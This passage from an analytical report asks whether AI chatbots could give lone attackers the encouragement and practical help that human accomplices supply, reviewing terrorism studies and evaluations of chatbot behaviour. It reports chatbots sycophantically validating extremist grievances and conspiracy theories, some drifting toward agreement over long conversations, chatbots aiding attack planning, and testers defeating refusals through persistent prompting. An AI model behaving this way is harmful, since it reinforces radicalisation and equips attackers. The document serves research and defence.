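Acting alone had no clear effect on whether an attack succeeded. In a model that included only the plotters' own characteristics, networks and behaviour, lone attackers had 0.71 times the odds of success of other attackers. When the researchers added targets, police activity and the difficulty of the plot, the figure rose to 2.14. Neither estimate is statistically distinguishable from no effect, and the higher one is compatible with anything from 0.8 to almost 6. One possible reason for the rise is that lone attackers were more likely to aim for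 mass casualties, and such plots fail more often, so some of their failures may be due to the kind of attack they chose rather than to acting alone.

In the same research, people who had radicalised in a clique were 5.5 times as likely as others to go on to violence rather than make only vague threats. This is one of the few comparisons with people who never acted. The difference may partly reflect who joins cliques, but it suggests that the company of others matters more to whether someone attempts an attack than to whether the attack succeeds.

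### Breivik and Kaczynski

Breivik and Kaczynski each spent years preparing and went to great lengths to stay unnoticed. Their cases show that a sufficiently capable and patient person doesn't need practical help. Their isolation had drawbacks, but it also protected them, because hardly anyone knew enough to report them.

The two men were not equally deadly, and Kaczynski stands out more for how long he avoided capture than for the number of his victims. The two cases also don't show that isolation usually helps an attacker. Both men are famous because they succeeded, and a recluse who worked on a plan for years and then abandoned it would leave little for researchers to find.

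An adviser who never talked to anyone else would suit a person like this very well, because it would reduce the disadvantages of isolation while preserving their secrecy. But capable people need advice least. Such an adviser might make a bigger difference to persistent people of middling ability, whom a group would reject and who would fail on their own.

### Attackers coached by text

In the mid-2010s, Islamic State operatives coached sympathisers abroad through messaging apps. HSToday describes such plots as "virtually planned", meaning that the attackers had sustained online contact with operatives who encouraged, instructed or advised them, but no physical connection such as training. These plots are the nearest precedent for an attacker advised by a chatbot, though an imperfect one because some coaches also arranged money or weapons.

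Lawfare cites a count of at least 16 virtually planned plots among 38 linked to Islamic State in Europe between January 2014 and October 2016. The political scientist John Mueller, in CTC Sentinel (2017), gives 19 for what appears to be the same set of plots. Three of the 19 involved people who had fought abroad, which would explain the difference. Mueller also points out that the evidence of instruction is weak in several cases, where the description includes the word "possible".

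In *The Threat to the United States from the Islamic State's Virtual Entrepreneurs*, published by the Combating Terrorism Center, Seamus Hughes and Alexander Meleagrou-Hitchens found that at least eight of 38 plots in the United States between March 2014 and March 2017 involved online coaches. The coaches encouraged plotters and introduced them to others more often than they directed a plot. The best known was Junaid Hussain, a British former hacker in Syria. One New Yorker asked him whether a friend's planned suicide attack was permissible, and Hussain said it was. Another coach promised Emanuel Lutchman, of Rochester, New York, that he would vouch for him with the Islamic State in Libya if Lutchman first carried out an attack at home.

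A chatbot could imitate the wording of such messages but not the senders' standing. Hussain could give permission because he belonged to the organisation his admirers wanted to join.

Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens call remote coaching "a game changer", but Mueller looks at much the same American cases and sees mostly incompetence. The attackers killed nobody in the seven plots he reviews. One plotter, Lutchman, was mentally ill and had no money, and all three of his supposed accomplices worked for the FBI. In another case, the coach unwittingly introduced his pupil to an FBI informant, so his help did the plot more harm than good. Coaches spent 17 months urging a small group in India to attack, but the group couldn't follow an instructional video and the police arrested its members. Mueller argues that a distant coach can't control such people or tell how unsuited they are.

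The European record is more serious. Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens report that Rachid Kassim, a French member of Islamic State, was thought to be behind more than half of the 17 plots that French authorities foiled in 2016. Mueller accepts that coaching mattered in the murder of an elderly priest in northern France, but doubts that it played a large part in the other fatal attacks.

None of this shows how the same people would have done without a coach. *By Order of the Islamic State* (Olde, 2018), a master's thesis at Leiden University, comes closest to a comparison. It divides 50 plots in Western Europe in 2015 and 2016 by how closely Islamic State was involved.

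| Islamic State's role | Plots | Successful | Simple plan | Complex plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspired the plot | 27 | 14 (52%) | 63% | 22% |
| Enabled it | 10 | 5 (50%) | 40% | 30% |
| Directed it | 13 | 3 (23%) | 31% | 46% |

On these figures, enabling a plot made no difference to its chance of success. But with only ten enabled plots, the true rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 81%. The category also covers more than coaching, because it includes plots for which Islamic State supplied weapons. And the organisation may have helped people who would otherwise have done nothing. If so, there would be more attempts, and therefore more attacks, even at the same success rate.

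The directed plots tended to be more ambitious, and the authorities discovered all ten of the failed ones before the attack. Olde suspects that intercepted messages, infiltration or conspicuous preparations gave them away. This seems to conflict with *“Virtual Planners” in the Arsenal of Islamic State External Operations* (2018), an article from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, which argues that virtually planned attacks in Europe and the United States did worse than those by returning foreign fighters. The disagreement may be about what counts as success. According to Mueller, three attacks accounted for most of the people terrorists killed in Europe between 2014 and 2016, and cells trained and sent by Islamic State carried out two of them. So directed plots may have failed more often and still killed far more people.

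Training in person had a limited effect too. In GNET's *Offline Versus Online Radicalisation* (2022), foreign fighters succeeded no more often than other attackers unless they had spent more than a year in terrorist training. People who had radicalised online were almost eight times as likely to fail as to succeed. Bournemouth University (2022) reports that attackers who had radicalised mainly online were the least successful, and that most of their plots ended at the planning stage. They may have failed because they had poor skills, or because the police can easily find people online.

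The same ambiguity limits what we can learn about AI from the coached plots. Some failed because the pupil was incompetent, and better text might not have changed that. Others failed because the coach or the pupil's online friends led the police to him. Someone who consulted only a chatbot would not meet an undercover agent this way, so the American record probably understates how useful text-only advice could be.

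### What a public movement supplies

Lone attacks come in waves. In Europe, those by Islamic State supporters increased from 2014, peaked in 2017 and then declined. A cluster of right-wing attacks followed the massacre at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019. The Christchurch attacker had invoked Breivik, and several later attackers invoked Christchurch, though most of these people had never met.

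Some attacks cluster without any contact between the attackers, since separate people may react to the same event. This happened after a Danish newspaper published cartoons of the prophet Muhammad, although activists first had to turn the cartoons into a symbol of injustice. Tactics also spread. One simple form of attack became common in Israel and the Palestinian territories, then among jihadists in Europe, and then among right-wing extremists who hated jihadists.

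Some attackers try to inspire others to follow them. *The Lone Wolf’s Pack* (2025) analyses nine manifestos by white supremacist attackers from 2011 to 2023. The manifestos share conspiracy theories, refer to earlier attackers and include technical guidance for later ones. *Imagined Extremist Communities* examines Breivik, the Christchurch attacker and Philip Manshaus, who attacked a mosque in Norway in 2019. It argues that an imagined community does for such people what a group would.

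A movement can therefore give a stranger a justification, some instruction and a sense of belonging. It also offers status, because an attacker can expect admirers to study what he did. Each attack shows others that a person can carry one out alone, and believing they could do the same helps sustain an intention to attack. Manifestos are poor evidence of how much these influences mattered, because their writers were choosing how to present themselves. A man may decide to attack for other reasons and then name a famous predecessor for publicity.

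For someone who already has all this, encouragement from a chatbot would mostly supplement it. But a manifesto is the same for every reader and cannot respond to a reader's doubts. Research on how new practices spread suggests that people who learn of an idea from the media usually want confirmation from someone they know before they act. Lone attackers on the edge of a milieu often lack such a person. A chatbot could fill that gap if it confirmed what the user wanted to believe, or it could raise the objections a friend might have raised.

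## Testing whether a model can supply encouragement and justification

Other people can encourage an attacker by agreeing with his grievance, telling him that killing would be right, pressing him to act, giving him the approval of someone whose opinion he respects, or offering him company and status. Studies of attackers mostly record these together, as in the 78% figure for encouragement. Each needs its own test because a chatbot could do some of them well and fail at others.

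### What encouragement consists of

Agreement with a grievance is the easiest kind of support for a model to give. The model needs no authority and no knowledge of the user beyond what he has typed, and one sympathetic sentence may be enough. Agreement is also the kind of support people can most easily get elsewhere, such as from a forum or a relative.

Moral permission is harder to test. A model would have to write that violence is justified, which developers train most chatbots not to do, and the reader would then have to feel less inhibited about killing. Researchers can read transcripts to see whether a model justifies violence, but testing the effect on readers would require offering real people permission to kill, which ethics committees are unlikely to allow.

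A model could also urge someone to act, as often as he liked. But only two of the 55 attackers in the 2018 study had an outsider who pressed or guided them towards an attack, so most attackers evidently act without such urging.

With authority, the speaker matters as much as the words. A chatbot can write the same permission that Junaid Hussain gave, but it lacks his standing in Islamic State. The exception is a user who credits the machine with authority himself. Jaswant Singh Chail, who tried to kill Queen Elizabeth II in 2021, regarded his companion chatbot as an angel, according to Allen (2025), in *Could Chatbots Seduce Us into Extremism?*

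A companion chatbot can keep someone company and praise them at any hour, as comrades partly do, but it can't give them status among other people, because no one else is in the conversation. Some attackers want strangers to admire them afterwards, and that audience exists whether or not they use a chatbot.

### From a grievance to a closed loop

*Intelligent Systems, Vulnerable Minds* (Kunst, Obaidi and colleagues, 2026), a review by psychologists, media researchers and computer scientists, gives the fullest account of how AI might lead someone to violence. It describes four stages. Recommendation algorithms first expose people to extreme material, then filtered feeds and suggested groups reinforce it. In the third stage people become part of an extremist community, and the fourth is violence. People can go back a stage or drop out altogether.

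Companion chatbots matter most in the third stage. The researchers suggest that AI could give a lone attacker a "synthetic group" that validates his grievances without human peers. Extremist recruiters might use AI to groom many people at once. People might also radicalise themselves while talking to an ordinary commercial companion chatbot, and only then would there be no human encourager.

Encouragement from a model would begin when the user complains about something and the model agrees. Training can make a model sycophantic, meaning prone to agree with or flatter the user, because developers reward the answers that people rate highly and people tend to like agreement. *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026) reports that ChatGPT was ten times as likely to respond affirmatively as critically in a sample of 47,000 conversations, though most of those conversations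 presumably had nothing to do with extremism.

Users can feel rapport with a chatbot because its replies sound warm and people readily attribute understanding and motives to a machine that writes fluent sentences. Researchers call this tendency the ELIZA effect. ICCT, a counterterrorism think tank in The Hague, thinks chatbots are more likely to accelerate radicalisation by accident in this way than AI-written propaganda is.

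A model adapts to what the user has already said, and some products carry this over from one session to the next, which lets the relationship build up. Varga argues in *The Counterterrorism Blind Spot* (2026) that each unchallenged extreme statement becomes the starting point for the next, and that the user doesn't notice how far his views have moved.

The conversation is also private, so no friend objects and no fellow member gets nervous. Dukić and colleagues call this a closed loop. Varga adds that the resulting beliefs feel like the user's own, because the model repeats his language and reasoning back to him. Programmes that try to discredit recruiters would then have no one to target. Kunst and colleagues suggest that some users might come to feel at one with an AI companion, as members of tightly knit groups do with each other, and be willing to act on its behalf.

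Kunst and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for these steps is uneven. They regard chatbots' tendency to affirm users and their effect on political attitudes as well supported. For a longer-term drift towards violence, they have mainly "anecdotal evidence and extrapolation", such as Chail's roughly 5,000 messages to his companion. Varga partly extends older ideas about radicalisation to a new setting. He also has a commercial interest in the problem, because he runs a firm that has built a system for monitoring people's conversations with AI.

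### Experiments with agreeable chatbots

Researchers have tested the early steps on ordinary people. The main result of Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) is that sycophantic AI makes people's attitudes more extreme and increases their overconfidence. This is roughly the effect that the first step of the mechanism requires, although holding an extreme attitude is still far from carrying out an attack.

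*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) comes closer to testing moral permission, though approving of how someone behaved in a quarrel is far from giving them permission to kill. Its two experiments had 1,604 participants. In one, people read about a quarrel and then saw an AI reply that either took the user's side or did not. In the other, people discussed a past conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. People whose side the AI took were less willing to repair the relationship. The researchers checked that their flattering chatbot endorsed people's behaviour about as often as leading commercial models did.

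Agreeable chatbots might also weaken the restraint that friends provide. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compares a chatbot that supports the user's views with a neutral one and reports the effect described in its title. If friends start to seem like hard work, a person may see less of those who would have objected to a plan, which matters most for someone with only one or two such friends.

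Researchers have also had AI systems try to make other AI systems more extreme. In *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (2026), the targets attached more importance to their beliefs, committed more money and time to them, and expressed more willingness to go to war. Their support for violent protest fell at first and was slightly higher than in a comparison group only after about ten turns. The experiment shows that models can write effective arguments of this kind, but it is weak evidence about people because the audience was software.

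### Ten chatbots and 1,800 replies

Dukić and colleagues tested what chatbots write to someone who seems to be radicalising. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank that studies extremism, published their study in July 2026, and the UK's AI Security Institute funded it with a grant.

Two analysts played users with complaints about Jews, women or migrants. For each type of complaint, they acted out three phases. In "priming" the user is curious or aggrieved but not yet an extremist, in "reinforcement" he is already convinced, and in "behavioural escalation" he wants to act. Every conversation opened with two fixed prompts and ran to at most ten. After the opening, the analysts followed a loose script and added their own prompts where they saw a weakness to probe. They did not try to bypass safeguards.

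Testing ten systems this way produced 180 conversations and about 1,800 replies. Both analysts rated each reply for risk from 1 (none) to 5 (critical). A 4 means the reply clearly reinforces harmful beliefs or hostility.

| System | Kind | Average risk | Replies rated 4 or 5, out of 180 | Change in risk, first to tenth turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General | 1.1 | 0 | 0.0 |
| Grok 4 | General | 1.3 | 2 | +0.1 |
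| ChatGPT-5.1 | General | 1.4 | 0 | +0.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | General | 1.4 | 2 | +0.5 |
| Character.ai | Companion | 1.6 | 5 | – |
| Llama, through Meta AI | General | 1.8 | 3 | +0.3 |
| Gemini 3 | General | 1.9 | 14 | – |
| Replika | Companion | 2.2 | 6 | +0.8 |
| Nomi | Companion | 2.2 | 22 | +1.5 |
| Arya | Fringe | 4.2 | 162 | 0.0 |

Arya belongs to Gab, a social network with many far-right users. Arya often brought up conspiracy theories that the analyst had not mentioned. It is also easy to find, because Gab's AI app has been in Apple's and Google's app stores since February 2026.

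The nine mainstream systems gave 54 high-risk replies out of 1,620, or one in 30. Nomi and Gemini produced two thirds of these, and the rate for the other seven was one in 70. The share of conversations with at least one high-risk reply could be a good deal higher, since the 54 replies came from between 10 and 50 of the 162 mainstream conversations, depending on how they clustered.

Some products agree with users far more often than others. Nomi accepted the user's framing without challenge in almost half of its replies, Replika in 42% and Gemini in 24%. ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok did so in between 3% and 7%. Some replies neither agreed nor disagreed, as when Replika responded to an analyst's accusation that Jews were complicit in crimes by thanking him for a pair of jeans.

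The three companions did worse than the general chatbots, with an average risk of 2.0 against 1.5. Three systems picked at random from the nine would average 2.0 or more only about one time in 28. However, the analysts had set up the companions as loyal, "judgement-free" and "edgy" friends, which may account for part of the gap. Character.ai, a companion, also scored better than Gemini and Llama.

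Sympathy alone doesn't seem to make a chatbot's replies risky. ChatGPT sympathised with the user's feelings in 43% of its replies and gave no high-risk ones, whereas Nomi did so in only 16% and gave more high-risk replies than any other mainstream system. A chatbot can evidently be kind to an angry person without endorsing his beliefs. Accounts of the closed loop tend to treat rapport and agreement as the same thing, but these results suggest considering them separately.

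Average risk in the mainstream systems rose from 1.6 on the first turn to 2.1 on the tenth, with Nomi and Replika contributing about half of the rise. In some conversations, Nomi rejected extremist claims early on but had adopted them by the tenth turn. The researchers suggest that a long conversation may weaken a model's early caution, or that the systems are designed to favour alignment with the user. The rise may also have occurred because the analysts pressed harder wherever a model wavered, which probably made the later prompts more difficult than the opening ones.

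The risk score hardly changed between the phases (1.8, 1.6 and 1.7). Dukić and colleagues find this worrying because they expected stronger safeguards once the user talked about acting. But the prompts became more extreme with each phase, so a steady score may mean the replies became somewhat firmer.

The most common harm was validating or introducing a conspiracy theory, which 121 of the 216 high-risk replies did. Arya wrote 104 of those 121. The mainstream systems did this only about 17 times, no more often than they encouraged lawful political action.

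None of the ten systems suggested violence, and nearly all of them, even Arya, argued against it when it came up. (Character.AI's chatbots did encourage violence in a separate test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate.) However, the analysts marked 12 replies as vague about violence or as treating it as an outcome. Nine of these came from mainstream systems, all in the phase where the user wanted to act. Another 29 replies encouraged preparation for war or vigilante groups, 26 of them from Arya. A determined reader might take a few of the replies as permission, but agreement was much more common.

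The results on belonging are more surprising. In 54 replies, 45 of them from Arya, chatbots directed the user to fringe groups or encouraged him to start one. Some replies named online communities and influencers hostile to women. Any belonging that followed would come from people, so in this report's terms the chatbot's role is addition. Joining a group would also bring the user back among others who might notice him.

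### What simulated users leave out

The analysts knew what they would argue, and no reply could comfort them, change their minds or bore them. Their transcripts show what chatbots offer, but not whether anyone would accept it or act on it. The one-in-30 figure also doesn't describe real use, because it depends on the prompts the analysts chose and on giving every system the same number of conversations.

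Real users also choose their chatbot. Someone who wants agreement and finds that Claude argues back can switch to Nomi or Arya, so the people of most concern may hear more agreement than the averages suggest, though they may also stay and listen. A ten-turn conversation reveals little about a relationship that lasts for months, and the chatbot could not become part of the analysts' lives as it might a real user's. Developers also revise these products often, so the scores for particular versions will soon be out of date.

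### Chatbots built to recruit

Jonathan Hall, the UK's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, has warned about chatbots that terrorists might create. In a report to Parliament in July 2025, he took the popularity of "sex-chatbots" as a sign that "terrorist chatbots could provide a new radicalisation dynamic". He also tested the idea on Character.ai, where users make and share personas. One persona, which its creator described as a senior Islamic State commander, glorified the organisation and tried to recruit him. Hall then made his own short-lived Osama bin Laden chatbot, which was equally forthcoming.

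Allen calls the experiment "crude but telling" and finds the warning reasonable but the evidence thin. Whoever made the commander chatbot was apparently joking or trying to shock. The demand for romantic chatbots doesn't show that people want terrorist ones. A recruit would also have to find the chatbot and keep returning to it, unless someone built personas that could seek out users. The platform might also take the chatbot down. Allen's own conversations were much like Hall's. A persona based on the fascist philosopher Julius Evola recommended an Australian neo-Nazi network as a place to start.

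These personas are a small test of whether a chatbot can gain authority by imitating someone who has it. The model had the commander's name and manner, but its users knew that a stranger could have written the persona in an afternoon. It would probably work best on someone who already wanted to believe in it. GNET makes a related point about chatbots modelled on murderers, and does not think that talking to them generally leads directly to violence.

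Dukić and colleagues say Hall's report also suggests that mainstream models may be a greater risk than purpose-built ones. Their results don't settle this, because the answer also depends on how many conversations of this kind each type of model has. Arya's rate of high-risk replies was 27 times the mainstream rate, so mainstream models would need 27 times as many of these conversations to produce the same number of high-risk replies. That is easily possible, given how many more people use them.

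### Talking people out of beliefs

Chatbots can also argue against what a user believes, and the evidence comes from much larger trials with real people. In experiments by Costello and others (2024), conversations with an AI greatly reduced belief in conspiracy theories. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) looked for the reason by removing possible causes one at a time. They studied 2,193 American adults who believed in some conspiracy theory.

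The effect persisted when the researchers told people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, when they presented the exchange as a debate, when they halved the length of the replies, and even when they replaced the conversation with a single message written for each person. It shrank substantially only when they instructed the model to persuade without evidence or arguments.

This result fits poorly with the closed-loop account, which attributes much of a model's influence to rapport and back-and-forth conversation. Both seem to have mattered little here. The comparison is imperfect because the exchanges were brief and the AI was opposing a belief instead of confirming it. If evidence is what persuades people, a model built to promote a conspiracy theory could supply cherry-picked or false evidence just as fluently, though these experiments did not test that.

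Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested AI conversations within days of two attacks, the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. A conversation about a related conspiracy theory lowered belief in it by about seven points out of 100 compared with a chat about something else, and by about six compared with a list of facts. After the attack on Trump, when little was known about the gunman, the AI relied less on facts and more on urging caution.

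The later effects were mixed. When a second gunman targeted Trump two months later, people who had been through the debunking conversation had about half the odds of thinking the truth would stay hidden from most people. In the follow-up to the Kirk experiment, the conversation made no clear difference to beliefs about a shooting at a church.

The conversations about Kirk did not reduce support for political violence either. Support was already near the bottom of the scale in every group, so it had hardly any room to fall. Almost any trial with ordinary volunteers would have the same problem, so the success in reducing belief in conspiracy theories isn't enough to show that violent intentions can be reduced too.

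Arguing with a chatbot doesn't reliably improve how people feel about political opponents. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), 527 Americans argued for or against their own position, either with a chatbot or in an essay written alone. Feelings toward opponents did not consistently improve more in the chatbot groups than in the essay groups, and much depended on how the researchers designed the dialogue.

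Some people are nevertheless trying to use the idea. Reuters' *Crisis contractor for OpenAI, Anthropic eyes a move to combat extremism* (2026) describes a tool under development in New Zealand that would direct ChatGPT users with violent extremist tendencies to support from both humans and a chatbot. Its users would differ from the participants in these trials, who had volunteered for a study and had no particular reason to leave.

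### Whether radicalisation needs people

In the CTC Sentinel article (2026) that raised the prospect of lone actors creating their own radicalisers, Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin of Coventry University also give reasons to doubt it. They argue that becoming a terrorist is still a social and unpredictable process, that technology may help it along but rarely causes it, and that nobody has shown how to automate it.

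They also point out that people are hard to persuade. Researchers once thought media messages worked like an injection, but people ignore most of what they see and interpret the rest through their existing beliefs and the people they know. This is why earlier fears about targeted political messages on social media proved exaggerated. Groups that rely on AI may also lose legitimacy with their supporters. Jihadists in particular value canonical religious authority and are unlikely to accept that an algorithm can speak for God.

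One objection is that most of this concerns winning over strangers. Someone who already has a grievance may need only agreement, and his existing beliefs are then no obstacle because the chatbot is confirming them. Milan Obaidi, one of the researchers behind the four-stage framework, similarly told the University of Copenhagen (2026) that AI does not create radicalisation "out of the blue" but can amplify known mechanisms in people already at risk. Talking privately to a chatbot is also unlikely to lower someone's standing in a movement, since other members never see the conversation.

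Company seems to be very important to attackers but not indispensable. American extremists who had radicalised in a clique were 5.5 times as likely as others to go on to violence. But in the 2018 study, at least nine of the 55 attackers found encouragement or justification without any recorded contact with radicals, so written or recorded material was apparently enough for some.

The experiments with conspiracy theories count against the stronger version of Glazzard and colleagues' claim about resistance to persuasion. One message tailored to the person could shift beliefs that many researchers had thought almost immune to argument. It made little difference that people knew the message came from a machine and was meant to change their minds. At least for beliefs about facts, then, machine output doesn't have to seem authentic to have an effect.

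A person can check a claim about a gunman's background, but someone who wants religious approval for an attack needs it from a source he regards as entitled to give it. The objection is strongest for this kind of approval and for status, since praise from an AI companion doesn't make a man a hero to the people he wants to impress.

The reply about agreement also has a weakness, because vast numbers of people hear that their grievances are justified and never hurt anyone. Agreement therefore can't be enough on its own to make someone attack. A potential attacker who lacked only agreement could usually have found it in a forum, so a chatbot would seldom change the outcome. The most likely exceptions are the rejected and withdrawn types of lone attacker, who have fewer people to turn to.

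Kunst and colleagues anticipate that studies of average users may find no effect. They argue that violent extremism is a rare outcome in a small group of vulnerable people, so averages can hide it. They are right, since an experiment with a thousand volunteers would almost certainly miss an effect confined to one person in 100,000. But this also makes their claim very hard to refute. Better evidence would have to come from studying people closer to violence, for instance by comparing the chatbot histories of aggrieved people who later attacked with those of similar people who did not.

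## Testing whether a model can supply planning, skills and materials

Practical help is easier to test than encouragement, because researchers can check whether a plan makes sense or whether a beginner has learned to do something difficult. Fewer lone attackers got practical help than encouragement. But the datasets miss people who found nobody to teach them and gave up, and a model that supplied practical help would matter most to them.

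### What a helper offers beyond a manual

Adam Hadley directs a non-profit organisation that works against terrorist use of the internet. In *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* he concedes that a determined person will eventually find most information anyway. He worries more about chatbots' ability to hold conversations, arguing that having "a bomb-making coach" is quite different from finding a manual.

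Unlike the writer of a manual, a friend can tailor advice to the attacker, knowing how much money he has, where he lives and what he is likely to get wrong. Models are also good at tailoring advice, but they know only what the user tells them, whereas a friend may know something the attacker never thought to mention.

A model can often help correct a mistake by explaining what went wrong from a description or a photograph, but someone first has to notice the mistake. Beginners often miss mistakes that an experienced person standing beside them would notice.

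People can physically demonstrate a movement and provide money and goods. A search engine can find a video of the movement but can't watch the learner try it. Planning depends mainly on tailored advice and correction. Learning a skill often requires a demonstration as well, and material help consists of the goods themselves.

Some human helpers offered only part of this. Islamic State's remote coaches worked by text, couldn't see what their pupils were doing and sometimes badly misjudged them. Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, says in the same article that lone attackers have to some extent moved from such coaches to AI, although he doesn't think AI has replaced humans. A chatbot may therefore compare well with a remote coach but still be a poor substitute for an instructor in the same room.

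### What chatbots answer when someone asks

Three organisations tested in 2025 and 2026 whether AI systems would help someone plan an attack. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested ten popular chatbots with CNN and published its results in March 2026. According to Insurance Business' *Most AI chatbots aid in planning violent attacks*, the researchers collected 720 responses across 18 scenarios in November and December 2025. That is four responses per chatbot for each scenario.

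Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* describes test scenarios that included school shootings, political assassinations and attacks on synagogues. The testers posed as users with an interest in violence, hinted at their motives and then asked about targets and weapons. According to Security Magazine's *8 in 10 AI Chatbots Likely to Help Plan Attacks, Hate Crimes* (2026), a response counted as assistance if it contained actionable information, as "not actionable" if the chatbot tried to help and failed, and as a refusal only if the chatbot explicitly refused.

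Eight of the ten chatbots assisted in more than half of their responses. Perplexity assisted every time and Meta AI 97% of the time. Claude refused most often (68%), followed by Snapchat's My AI (54%). Claude was also the only one that consistently discouraged the user, in 76% of its responses. Because it refused in only 68%, it must have discouraged the user without refusing outright in at least 8%, or about six of its 72 responses. Some chatbots argued against violence and then gave the information anyway.

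The test mainly measures whether chatbots react to signs that a user is dangerous, and is weaker evidence of how useful their help was. For example, some testers received a map of a high school campus. Giving one to someone who has just hinted at a school shooting is alarming, but that person could probably have found one alone within minutes. Gizmodo considered the results striking but limited in scope and statistical rigour.

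*AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), from Hadley's organisation, Tech Against Terrorism, announced a benchmark, or standard test, of the help that models give. It tested 27 models on almost 2,500 questions based on real terrorist uses, with no follow-up questions. Around a third of the responses gave usable help, 57% were full refusals, and roughly one in ten were neither.

The models differed widely in how often they complied. Two of the 27 were open-weight models with their safety controls removed, and they complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If every model got the same number of requests, and if complying means giving a usable answer, the other 25 gave usable answers to about 27% of requests on average.

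The models refused around 80% of questions about explosives, but only about a third of questions about knives and some other weapons. The low rate for knives is less worrying because someone who intends to use a knife hardly needs instructions. Tech Against Terrorism warns against treating a refusal rate as a safety rating, since how dangerous the help is matters more than how often a model refuses.

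The organisation calls its results a conservative floor. It asked single questions, only in English, and covered 26 of the 151 types of use it had identified. A real user can ask again, say what he didn't understand and build on the answer.

In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for Congress, covertly tested what a persistent user could get from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok (*Artificial Intelligence*). GAO investigators randomly assigned each platform one of two scenarios, a bombing in a city or an attack on the electricity grid, and tested each platform once, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). All four produced plans the investigators judged viable, each in under 12 hours.

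The plans were specific, which made them more like a helper's advice than a manual. All four platforms suggested a location. Three suggested when to attack, and two of those gave an exact date and time (FedScoop, *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*, 2026). Experts told the investigators that the devices would work and that the attack on the grid would have an effect.

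But site visits also turned up mistakes. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports that one plan put roads in the wrong place and another missed high walls that would have made the targets hard to see. A local accomplice would probably have known about the walls, but an attacker working from the plan alone would have had to go and look, as the investigators did.

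Every platform at some point refused a request, removed information or suspended an account, but the investigators overcame the safeguards each time. One company counted more than 300 prompts in its part of the test. About a third led to harmless answers, a third to refusals and a third to suggestions of something less harmful, so the investigators got what they wanted from that platform only after around 200 refusals and safer suggestions.

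Claude refused most often in the first test and was among the safest models in the second, but it also gave GAO a viable plan. How often a model refuses isolated questions is therefore a poor guide to what a patient and knowledgeable user can get from it. Would-be attackers may be less patient and knowledgeable than GAO's testers, who were professional investigators, and GAO acknowledges that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience. GAO also ran the test only once per platform, so it is unclear how often a second attempt would have worked. Four successes out of four are compatible with a true success rate as low as 40%.

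The companies replied that they had improved their products since the tests, and Google pointed out that the investigators had used earlier models. Anthropic said it couldn't verify the findings but didn't dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content out of an AI system.

### The missing comparison with search

None of the three tests measured uplift. To find it, researchers have to know how people do without the AI.

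GAO says the information its investigators obtained "wasn't new", and that the platforms assembled it within hours instead of weeks or months. If so, the benefit was speed. But no investigators did the same job with a search engine for comparison, so the weeks or months are an estimate. Tech Against Terrorism says its usable answers go beyond what is easily found by web search. That is the right standard, but its announcement doesn't mention anyone searching for the same things, so this seems to be a judgement rather than a measurement.

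Saving a few weeks would make little difference to most autonomous attackers, who prepared for years on average. Those weeks would be a large part of the planning time for volatile attackers, who took only months, but these attackers seem the least inclined to plan.

The scenarios were also more ambitious than most lone attacks. For example, most of the plots that Islamic State merely inspired had simple plans. A chatbot that can write a complicated plan adds little to a simple attack unless it leads the attacker to try something harder, which could make the attack deadlier or cause it to fail.

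### Novices with and without a model

Two trials published in February 2026 compared people who had AI models with people who had only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested beginners in a laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave people questions and problems to solve on a computer. Both trials focused on biology because of the fear that models could help novices make biological weapons.

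| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People | 153 beginners, mostly undergraduates | 57 people new to biology |
| Task | Five hands-on laboratory tasks over eight weeks | Eight sets of written and computer tasks, the longest taking up to 13 hours |
| Comparison group | Internet without AI | Internet without AI |
| Main result | 5.2% completed the core tasks with models, 6.6% without | People with models were 4.16 times as accurate |
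| 95% interval for the ratio | 0.24 to 2.62 | 2.63 to 6.87 |
| Main models | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini; GPT-5 for the last two weeks | Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini |

Together, the laboratory tasks stood in for the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants got safety training and a fully equipped laboratory, but no protocols and no advice from staff. The researchers randomly assigned participants to the two groups, and the people assessing the results didn't know who had used AI.

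Only nine of the 153 participants finished the core tasks, four with models and five without. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. They calculate that, given the actual success rate in the group without models, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

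People with models showed more of the smaller signs of progress. Beginners did best at growing cells, where 69% of those with models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without. Those with models also succeeded about six days earlier, and they were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks after the trial, Hong and colleagues estimate that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range is 0.74 to 2.62, so the benefit is modest at best and there may be none.

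The benefit was much larger for written work on the computer than for laboratory work. The two intervals in the table are close but don't overlap, which suggests that the difference is real, although the trials also differed in many other ways. Ten people answered all the short questions, which made up six of the eight sets, so those results depend heavily on a few individuals. The participants were new to biology, but some had experience prompting or testing AI systems.

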